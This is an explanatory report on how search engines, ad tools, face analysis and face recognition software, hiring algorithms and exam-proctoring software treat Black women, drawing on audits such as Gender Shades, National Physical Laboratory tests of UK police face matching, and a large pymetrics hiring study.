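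The saved page also does not show how it affected the people who saw it. Noble cites a 2012 Pew Research Center survey in which 73% of search engine users said most or all of the information they found was accurate and trustworthy. Only 38% knew there was a difference between paid and unpaid results. She also cites an experiment in which Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson manipulated search rankings to favour one political candidate. This shifted participants' voting preferences, and 75% of them did not notice. Both studies make it plausible that a demeaning first page of results does harm, but neither measured the effect on a girl who searches for girls like herself and finds pornography, or on the classmate who sees it next to her.

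### Arrest records and "unprofessional" hair

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who is Black, noticed that searching for her own name brought up ads suggesting an arrest record. Digital Trends cites her discovery as an early example of discrimination in tools that people assume are objective. Sweeney then tested whether such ads appeared more often with Black names, and published the results in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013).

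She collected 2,184 full names of real people with first names given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. She searched for each name on Google and on the Reuters news website, which carried advertisements supplied by Google. Many of the advertisements came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records. The company used neutral wording in some advertisements and asked in others whether the person had been arrested.

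On the Reuters site, Instant Checkmate's advertisements appeared with 488 Black-sounding names and 638 white-sounding ones. The word "arrest" appeared in 60% of the advertisements for Black-sounding names and 48% of those for white-sounding names, which made the rate 25% higher for Black-sounding names. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The advertisements appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name. An employer who looked up an applicant could see the word and wrongly conclude that the applicant had been arrested, which would turn a representational harm into an allocative one.

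Sweeney could not tell who or what had caused the difference. Instant Checkmate might have written harsher text for Black names, but the company told her that it had given Google the same text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. When an advertiser supplied several texts, Google's software showed the ones people clicked on more often. If users clicked on "arrested?" slightly more often when the name sounded Black, the software would show it more often with such names. The bias would then have started with users' clicks, and Google's system would have spread it to other users. Sweeney's main comparison also combined men's and women's names, so it shows a racial gap but not whether Black women fared better or worse than Black men.

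In 2016 Bonnie Kamona, a business student, drew wide attention with a much simpler test. She searched Google's images for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" and then for "professional hairstyles for work". The first search returned mostly Black women with natural hair, and the second mostly white women. She compared just two pages of pictures, without sampling or counting, but the contrast was plain enough that other people could see it by repeating the search.

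Leigh Alexander reported in The Guardian that many of the pictures came from blogs and articles, often by people of colour, that objected to prejudice about Black hair. Image search relied heavily on the words around a picture. If a woman posted a photograph of her braids and asked why her manager called them unprofessional, the software could match her picture to "unprofessional" even though she was objecting to that description. This is evidence against the theory that search results simply reflect what the writers of the source pages believe.

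ATTN's *Searching Google for 'Beautiful Woman' Reveals Biases* (2016) reported on a team at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil that collected image search results to see which women were presented as attractive. ATTN searched for "beautiful woman" and found, in line with the team's findings, that most of the women looked white and all were fairly young. This is erasure of Black women by the search engine, and a test that looked only for insults would not detect it.

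### Sexualisation by nationality

Noble had studied a few phrases closely. A decade later, Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh systematically audited the same problem. In *Foreign beauties want to meet you* (2022), they examined Google's unpaid and sponsored text results for men and women of different nationalities. They found that the results sexualised women, particularly those from the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *Searching for (and Finding) Neocolonial Fantasies* (2022), their conference paper, extended the question to ethnicity and religion.

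The audit varied both gender and nationality, so it could compare women with men and one nationality with another, which was not possible with Noble's single saved page. But nationality is an imperfect proxy for race, since almost all Nigerian women are Black while many Brazilian women are not, and neither search provides evidence about Black women in the United States. The finding supports Noble's wider claim that search results sexualise women of colour, but it does not give a rate for Black women.

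In *'Racy' women on Google image search*, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle examined the sites behind similar results. Many belonged to marriage agencies that charged men a fee to meet women of a particular nationality. Others offered stereotyped advice on dating them. One site, in the first row of Google's results, contrasted Ukrainian brides with "career-oriented" Western women. Most Ukrainians are white, so skin colour alone cannot explain these results either. An industry had written pages in English for Western men about women in other countries, using phrases those men were likely to type, much as pornographers had done with "black girls".

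Google now places AI-written summaries above many of its links. Findings about ranked links may not apply to these summaries, since a summary can leave out a pornographic site and still contain a stereotype. Because a summary's wording can vary, an auditor would have to run each query many times and check each summary against the pages it draws on.

### The tools that advertisers use

In July 2020 Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin, reporters at The Markup, tested Google's Keyword Planner, which suggests phrases that advertisers might want their ads to appear beside. They entered "Black girls" and got 435 suggestions. Their published data, *investigation google keyword planner*, shows that they collected the lists between 8 and 12 July and exported each one with and without Google's filter for "adult ideas". The filter removed 203 of the 435 suggestions, so Google's own software had classed nearly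 half of them as adult and still offered them by default. Many of the remaining 232 also led to pornography.

The reporters also compared other groups, including boys. Most suggestions for "Latina girls" and "Asian girls" were pornographic, as were most of those for boys of the same ethnicities, according to a summary by Business of Tech (2020). The tool suggested nothing for "White girls" and "White boys". This looks like a racial bias that affected both sexes, with no clear sign of a separate bias against Black girls. The lack of suggestions for white children is odd, since pornographers use those phrases too. Google may have suppressed them earlier, which would mean that somebody had noticed the problem for white children and had not checked the other groups.

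The finding also bears on the argument about responsibility, because Google had cleaned up the search results for "black girls" about eight years earlier, so it knew about the association and had been able to act on it. Yet it left the same association in a product it sold to advertisers. The Markup's *Can Big Tech Fix Its Racist Algorithms?* (2020) illustrates the point with a hypothetical human salesperson who answers an advertiser's question about reaching Black girls with a list of pornographic terms.

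The Root's *Google's Online Marketing Tool Identified 'Black Girls' Searches With Porn* reported that when The Markup asked for comment, Google blocked suggestions for every combination of a racial or ethnic term with "girls" or "boys". This removed the pornographic suggestions, but it also meant that someone advertising a science club for Black girls would get no suggestions at all.

The next year, The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) showed that Google also blocked terms in the tool advertisers use to find YouTube videos to advertise on. Advertisers could not search for "Black Lives Matter" but could search for "White lives matter". Google responded by blocking almost all the hate terms on The Markup's list, but it also blocked many more terms about racial justice. A letter from the civil rights group Color of Change, quoted in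 The Markup's *Citing Markup Investigation, Civil Rights Group Demands Racial Equity Audit at Google* (2021), gave "Black girls matter" and "Black excellence" as examples. Blocking such terms can cost Black video makers money, because advertisers who want to support their work cannot find it this way. Google also changed how it blocked terms, so no one outside the company could repeat the investigation.

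## Benchmark tests of face analysis and face recognition

Face analysis and face recognition software is easier to test than a search engine, because researchers can run it on photographs of people whose gender or identity they already know and count its errors. The audits of Google could not produce an error rate, because there is no correct page of search results to compare with.

Face analysis and face recognition are different tasks. Face analysis estimates something about a person, such as gender, from a single picture. An error might cause an advertising screen to greet a woman as "sir". Face recognition compares pictures to determine whether they show the same person, and an error can lead the police to suspect someone innocent. The same company may sell both, but a high error rate on one task does not establish a high error rate on the other.

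### Guessing gender

The benchmark that made the subject famous tested only gender guesses. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru pointed out that the standard collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so a product could score well while failing on many others. They assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They labelled each face as female or male and graded the skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, six types that dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. The three lightest types made up one group and the three darkest the other. Buolamwini and Gebru then ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold Face++. The error rates were:

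| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's product had an error rate 11.7 points higher for darker-skinned men than for lighter-skinned men, and 6.8 points higher for lighter-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. If these differences were additive, the error rate for darker-skinned women would have been 18.8%. It was 34.7%, an interaction effect of about 16 points. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so a test that used only men would have found no problem with skin type.

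The figures describe darker-skinned women, who are not quite the same group as Black women, though most of those in this set were African politicians. The test also used only two gender categories, and its images were clear portraits, which are easier to analyze than most pictures.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. They also tested two companies that the first study had not named, and the rate was 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos, a smaller American firm. These results suggest that publicly naming a company made it improve, but five companies are too few to be sure, and a company that knows the test can tune its product to similar pictures.

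Microsoft responded in June 2018 by announcing that it had cut its errors for darker-skinned people by up to twenty times. IBM released a new version and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own similar test set, far below the rate Raji and Buolamwini found when they tested the product themselves. Amazon objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested face analysis, not face recognition, and had used an outdated version. The two tasks do differ, and the study could not show how often Amazon's software would match a Black woman to a stranger. But Amazon also sold gender classification, so this difference did not refute the study's finding about it.

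### NIST's tests of matching

Better evidence on matching comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software that developers submit. Its December 2019 report covered 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The rate of false positives, in which the software matches two different people, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, still gives that range. In searches of American police mugshots, NIST found higher false positive rates for African American women. The gaps varied greatly between algorithms and were very small for a few of the most accurate ones.

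More recent NIST results show progress in absolute terms. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* compares products that the German company Cognitec submitted in 2018 and 2024. The false match rate for women from West Africa aged 65 and over, the highest of any group, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%.

Large relative gaps remain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation cited in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for women over 65 from West Africa as for men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. The ratio alone doesn't show how often people are falsely matched. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800, which is low for a single comparison but high for a search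 through millions of faces. The two groups also differ in race, gender and age, so the ratio doesn't show how much each contributes to the gap.

### The software behind the UK Police National Database

British police run about 25,000 searches a month on about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, in its *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. An officer typically submits a still from a security camera, and the software looks for similar faces among the photographs. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, carried out the test on Cognitec software from 2020 and describes it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test gives separate results for Black women, so it is the most useful public test of face matching for this subject.

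The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. Of these, 60 described themselves as Black women, 51 as Black men, 82 as white women, 86 as white men, 53 as Asian women and 45 as Asian men. Some photographs imitated custody pictures, others were taken with a police phone or an ordinary camera, and some were selfies. The database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 for each of the six subgroups.

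The laboratory then ran two sets of searches. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer, which the software should have found. For the other 3,914, the laboratory removed that picture, so any match was false. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one face above the face-match threshold.

With no threshold, the software ranked the correct picture first in 3,510 (99.9%) of the 3,513 searches where the database contained one. But without a threshold the software cannot return an empty result, so it returns the closest faces even when the person is not in the database.

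Raising the threshold removes false matches and loses some true ones. At 0.7, the software found 99.8% of the true matches, but 32.6% of the searches with nothing to find returned someone anyway. At 0.8 the figures were 99.0% and 2.7%, and at 0.9 they were 91.9% and zero. The false positive rates for each subgroup were:

| Subgroup | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
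| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

Black women had the most false matches at every threshold that produced any. At 0.8, the interaction effect is (9.9 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.0), or 9.4 percentage points. The separate effects of race and gender would add up to a rate of 0.5% for Black women, so nearly all of their rate comes from the combination of the two. The interaction also appears when the rates are compared as ratios. At 0.75, where every subgroup has some false matches, Black women's rate is 12 times white women's, while Black men's is about 4 times white men's.

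### What the pooled figures hide

The laboratory also reported a rate of 5.5% for Black people as a whole at a threshold of 0.8. Weighting each subgroup's rate by its number of volunteers gives the same figure:

**(60 × 9.9 + 51 × 0.4) ÷ 111 = 5.5%**

Hardly anyone in the test faced a risk close to 5.5%, the false match rate for Black people overall. That rate is about half the rate for Black women and almost fourteen times the rate for Black men. The rate for all women, 3.8%, is even further from Black women's rate because most of the women were white or Asian. Readers who saw only the separate results for race and gender would learn that Black people and women each had more false matches, but could reasonably assume that Black men shared the problem.

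Sixty women is a small sample. Their 9.9% rate has a standard error of 2.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for Black men, and chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. The laboratory made many comparisons without correcting for their number, but this difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction.

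The large standard error also suggests that false matches were concentrated among some of the women. If the laboratory calculated it across people, the women's individual rates had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points around their average of 9.9%. Many of the sixty must then have had few or no false matches, while others were repeatedly matched to strangers. The average may therefore be a poor guide to any one Black woman's risk.

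False matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women (9.9%) as for white women (0.1%), a ratio that some press coverage emphasised. The rate for white women appears to be based on about one false match in roughly 800 searches, so one more would have halved the ratio. The difference of almost ten percentage points is more reliable.

### Black men and missed matches

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false matches, but it missed 17.0% of true matches for Black men, 9.9% for Black women, 9.5% for white men, 7.9% for white women, 3.1% for Asian women and 1.0% for Asian men. The gap between Black men and Black women fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the laboratory's limit of 0.05). The software missed significantly more true matches for Black people overall than for white people.

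Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 cut missed matches for Black men from 17.0% to 1.1% but raised false matches for Black women from zero to 9.9%. The subgroup the software treats worst therefore depends on both the threshold and the kind of error.

The two errors also do different harm. When a missed match keeps the police from identifying a suspect, the suspect may benefit at the victim's expense. A missed match is worse for the person in the picture when she needs the software to recognise her, for instance to unlock a phone or start a monitored exam.

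### Who bears a false match

A false match in this kind of search harms someone already in the database, whose custody photograph now appears on a list of possible suspects. She may be hundreds of miles away and unaware of the search. The person in the security camera picture is not harmed by the false match, since the police do not know who she is. In the United States, such a match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman in Detroit.

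Most false matches come from the same subgroup as the person in the submitted picture. The laboratory therefore calculated each subgroup's share of the top false matches. When it gave each subgroup an equal share of the searches and set the threshold at 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches and white men 4%. With no threshold, the shares were 20% and 13%. A threshold reduces false matches for everyone, but it can increase one subgroup's share of those that remain.

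The laboratory then changed the mix of searches to resemble arrests in England and Wales, where Black women are about 1% of the people arrested in these six subgroups and white men about 69%. With this mix, Black women made up 9% of the top false matches, about nine times their share of arrests, and white men made up 29%. In 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database, a Black woman would appear at the top of the list about 12 times and a white man about 38 times. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias.

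The real database also differs from the test in its demographic mix. The laboratory gave every subgroup about 30,000 photographs so that it could compare them on equal terms. If the 19 million photographs in the national database follow the pattern of arrests, about 190,000 show Black women and about 13 million show white men. That is about six times as many Black women as in the test, but more than 400 times as many white men, so white men have far more chances of resembling someone in the database. Their false positive rate in real searches is therefore unlikely to be zero, and the gap between them and Black women could be narrower than in the test. The test is good evidence that the software confuses Black women with one another more easily, but it cannot show how often this happens in police work.

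### Why some faces score as too alike

Developers train recognition software on many pictures of each person. Training adjusts the lists of numbers so that those for pictures of the same woman are close together and those for pictures of different women are further apart. If the training set contains few Black women, the software has few examples from which to learn how to tell them apart. It may then rely on features that many Black women share, which distinguish them from other people but not from each other, so their lists end up close together. A threshold of 0.8 will then produce more false matches among Black women than among other people.

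With only a small degree of crowding, software could distinguish almost every pair of Black women correctly and still return a stranger in one search out of ten. If all false matches for a Black woman come from the 30,000 photographs of other Black women, and each comparison is independent, a false positive rate of 9.9% requires only about 3.5 false matches per million comparisons. For Black men, a rate of 0.4% would require about 0.13 per million.

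The laboratory did not examine the training data, so this explanation is plausible but unproven in Cognitec's case. NIST's 2019 report offers some support for it, because several algorithms developed in Asia lacked the large gap between Asian and white faces that was common in others. Lighting and camera settings can also remove detail from images of darker faces.

Tests of other products on the same volunteers suggest that Black women's faces are not inherently harder to tell apart. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* summarizes the laboratory's earlier test of software made by the Japanese company NEC and used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. It reports no demographic variation in retrospective searches. Since the faces and photographs were the same, the difference must lie largely in the software and its settings.

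Cognitec made a similar point in its defence. A manager told Biometric Update that the version in the national database, 5.5, dated from 2020 and that the company had since released several upgrades, up to version 5.9, which had "significantly minimized bias". The laboratory did not test version 5.9. If the claim is correct, the police were using software with a flaw its maker had already reduced.

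### The dispute over the threshold

The Home Office published the laboratory's results on 4 December 2025, but documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, show that police chiefs had known of the findings since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

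The higher threshold had reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change also greatly reduced bias by race, age and gender, but judged the harm to police work too great.

The strength of that argument depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, which the percentages do not show. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of true matches. If the same were true of real searches, most of the lost leads would have been false. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, and a blurred still from a security camera gets a lower score even when the match is correct. A high threshold could therefore have removed many more true matches than the test suggests. To find out, police forces would have needed to check a sample of the lost leads and count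 how many identified the right person.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that wrong matches waste police time.

Neither the Home Office nor the council would say which threshold the police were using, but the Home Office did disclose that the software found the true match in over 99% of searches at that threshold. In the laboratory's results, the rate was 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, so the police setting was probably 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 9.9% of the test searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a stranger. The Home Office wrote that the software was more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances", which understates a gap that affected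 Black women at every threshold below 0.9 in the table.

The Home Office's main defence was that people check the results. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and the police must look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office also said it had reissued the training and guidance. These checks could stop many errors from doing harm, but the laboratory did not test them. They may also work less well on the faces that the software confuses, because it selects the strangers who look most like the suspect.

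The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before. It called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked for urgent clarity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*, the association representing the elected commissioners who oversee police forces said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

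### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office had already bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) describes running the same searches through it. Idemia uses a different scale for its scores. Every true match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051, so a threshold of 3,500, for example, separated them with no errors for any subgroup.

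That is a large improvement, but it does not guarantee equal results in use. The sixty Black women account for about 590 searches with no true match. Finding no errors in 590 independent searches would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%, and the uncertainty is greater here because the searches include several pictures of each woman and so are not independent. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike, and poor pictures would lower the scores of true matches. Under those conditions, the wide gap between true and false match scores could shrink or disappear.

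At a threshold of 2,010, outside the error-free range, the new software's false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women, 3.6% for Black men, 3.2% for white women and 3.8% for white men. These differences were not statistically significant. At 7,727, also outside that range, it missed 9.8% of true matches for Black women, 4.7% for Black men, 5.7% for white women and 4.0% for white men. The gap between Black women and Black men was statistically significant. Black men had the most missed matches with the old software, but Black women had the highest rate of each error with the new software at these thresholds.

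The choice of setting therefore still matters. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test said that the recommended settings would draw on the laboratory's results and other evidence. It added that the police could consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". In 2024, the police made and then reversed such a decision.

### Developments in 2026

Lord Alton, chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, raised the same gap in the safeguards in a letter to the Home Secretary on 19 March 2026, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). He observed that a minister's description of the new software as a pilot implied that police elsewhere were still using the old software. He asked when it would be replaced, whether police had to keep to the settings without significant bias, and how many people had been arrested because of a mistaken identification. By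 then the committee had heard allegations of wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities, one of them more recent than the laboratory's report. In November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database.

Police also use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. A woman who is wrongly matched may have to prove her identity in the street. Parliament's research office, POST, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25 were correct, which means about 0.5% of alerts were wrong. It also reports a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which is lower because it is a share of everyone who walked past the cameras. Neither figure is broken down to show the rate for Black women.

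Laboratory results for live systems also depend on the setting. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that a test of Corsight's software found no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. The regulator, the ICO, disclosed in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police had nevertheless paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The force told Liberty Investigates that it had reviewed the results with the supplier, sought further academic advice and revised its procedures (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*).

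On 4 November 2026 the government said it would introduce a law specifically for police use of biometric technology, including face recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

Later that month, the police inspectorate reported on retrospective searches. The Home Office had asked it to investigate after the laboratory's findings. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Under the stricter threshold in 2024, the figure was 14%. The two counts may not cover exactly the same searches, but the difference suggests that the police had not returned to the stricter threshold.

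The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some officers had relied on possible matches without enough checks. This undermines the Home Office's assurance that human review protects people from the bias. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so some people exposed to false matches should not have been in the database. Police did not always record their searches, which makes it hard to find out how often a Black woman has become a suspect because her face resembled someone else's.

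## Outcome records from hiring, exam monitoring and medical imaging

Some hiring companies, universities and hospitals keep better records than the police kept of their face searches, and researchers have used these records to study real applicants, students and patients. The records include factors that laboratory tests leave out, such as which jobs people apply for, how well lit their rooms are during an exam, and what doctors wrote about their X-rays. Because these factors differ between groups, it is hard to tell how much of a gap in outcomes the software causes.

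### Four million job applications

The largest study of this kind, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Pymetrics assessed applicants with 12 or 16 online games instead of résumés. The games were meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current staff in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at the 42%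 that the model did not recommend.

The researchers judged the results by the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to decide whether a selection procedure needs closer scrutiny. For example, if the tool recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 40 of 100 Black applicants (40%) for a finance job, the impact ratio is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the gap between the two rates is also statistically significant, meaning that the gap divided by its standard error is at least 1.96. Here the result is 3.3. With 20 white and 10 Black applicants and the same rates, it would be 1.0, and the position would not be counted as showing adverse impact.

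The rule compares each group with whichever group the tool recommends most often. An employer can fail it without intending to discriminate, and failing does not prove that the employer broke the law.

Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) had an adverse impact on them. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these 82 positions, which received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. A summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the 26% as a share of applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for the 82 positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

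The adverse impact disappeared when the researchers pooled all the positions. Overall, the tool recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90. The company had published pooled audits with similar results. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that those audits had led her to expect the algorithms to be "an example of best practice".

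Stanford HAI explains the effect of pooling with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. For example, suppose the finance job above is pooled with a warehouse job for which the tool recommends 70 of 100 Black applicants and 100 of 200 white applicants. Across the two jobs, the tool recommends exactly 55% of each group. In the real data, only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so there was probably little cancelling out of this kind. Pooling diluted the results from positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants, because nearly nine in ten of the tested positions had no such impact.

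Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance, which is a possible argument for pooling them. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, which cut the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. The federal guidelines also apply to each job separately, because an applicant rejected for a finance job doesn't benefit when the tool favors applicants for warehouse jobs. New York City's guidance for its law on hiring algorithms nevertheless appears to tell auditors to merge the data from all of a vendor's clients.

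Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

### Black women in the hiring records

The main text of the paper covers race alone, but an appendix reports Black women separately:

| Subgroup | Applications recommended | Positions with adverse impact on the subgroup | Share of the subgroup's applications sent to those positions |
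|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 53.0% | 56 | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 71 | 35.4% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 57 | 19.6% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 45 | 19.5% |
| White women | 58.2% | 3 | 0.7% |
| White men | 58.3% | 4 | 0.9% |

The first column shows a racial gap with little sign of an extra penalty for Black women. The interaction effect is (53.0 − 58.2) − (52.0 − 58.3), or +1.1 percentage points, so Black women did slightly better than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. Black women fare worst in the last column. About 51% of them applied to at least one position with an adverse impact on Black women, while the equivalent figure for Black men was 41%.

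These results are compatible because the last column depends on where people applied. Fewer positions had an adverse impact on Black women than on Black men, but each of them received about 530 applications from Black women, while each position with an adverse impact on Black men received about 425 from Black men. A check on gender alone would have missed almost all of this, since under 1% of women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on women.

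Splitting applicants by race and gender raised the share of positions that failed from 26% for Black applicants overall to 44% for Black women and 35% for Black men. The researchers compared each subgroup with the most favoured subgroup at that position. The highest rate among eight subgroups is usually higher than the highest among four racial groups, so more positions fail. The rise from 26% to 44% therefore doesn't measure the added disadvantage of being a woman. A better measure of the difference is the number of recommendations each subgroup lost by this standard, which equalled 11.5% of Black women's applications and 10.1% of Black men's.

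When employers rely on one vendor, the same person can also be rejected repeatedly. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at several employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues then had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But an applicant would have to apply to about 25 positions to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The researchers do not break these figures down by race or gender, so it remains unknown whether Black women are rejected from every position more often than other people.

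### Exam monitoring

Many universities adopted automated exam monitoring during the pandemic. The software watches students through their webcams and flags behaviour that might indicate cheating, such as moving out of view. If it fails to detect the face of a student sitting in front of the camera, it may treat her as absent.

Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, examined the reports that one such product, Respondus Monitor, gave to instructors. They used one exam from each of four large science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020, with 357 students in all. A researcher graded each student's skin tone from a photograph, and the university supplied their recorded sex. A second researcher graded 40 of the photographs and chose exactly the same grade only 47% of the time, so the team merged six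 grades into three groups:

| Skin tone | Students | Average flags per exam | Share of exam with face detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 92% |

Most of the flags for darker-skinned students, 4.79 out of 6.07, were for being missing from the picture. The software also gave each student a low, medium or high priority score to show the instructor whose video to review first. Darker-skinned students were significantly more likely to get a medium or high score. Black students also had higher scores and more flags than white students.

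Women and men overall received similar numbers of flags, but the 24 darker-skinned women received 5.6 times as many as lighter-skinned women. The team concluded that the software was most biased against darker-skinned women, but the evidence for a separate effect on women is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The software detected the faces of darker-skinned women for 78% of the exam and those of darker-skinned men for 81%, compared with 92% for lighter-skinned women and 94% for lighter-skinned men. The difference between skin tones was 14 points among women and 13 among men, so nearly all the gap in face detection follows skin tone. The results for darker-skinned men were often not statistically significant, but the study included only 17 such men.

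The study cannot support conclusions about Black women specifically. Some racial groups had too few students to divide by sex, so the researchers used skin tone instead.

The team watched the available videos of 298 students to check for cheating. They saw possible cheating by 12 students, none of them Black, and found no significant differences by skin tone, race or sex. The software had given eight of the 12 a low priority score, but had given 65 students in the full sample a medium or high one. It was therefore poor at detecting cheating as well as unequal in whom it flagged. But 12 cases are too few to compare groups reliably, and a reviewer cannot see notes or a phone kept out of view.

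The videos also showed other possible causes. Students with darker and medium skin tones were more likely to have a light behind or beside them, which makes a face harder to detect. But lighting did not differ significantly between racial groups, so it does not readily explain the gap between Black and white students. Darker-skinned women also had significantly more flags for interrupted internet connections than any other subgroup, so some of their extra flags may have been unrelated to how the software handled their faces.

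Respondus, the software's maker, writes in its general statement on fairness that it systematically tests its algorithms for fairness by age, gender and skin tone. The statement does not reply directly to the study. Respondus also offers a paper on its own test, which used a collection of videos called Casual Conversations. Such a test can show how well software detects faces, but not how often it flags students taking real exams at home.

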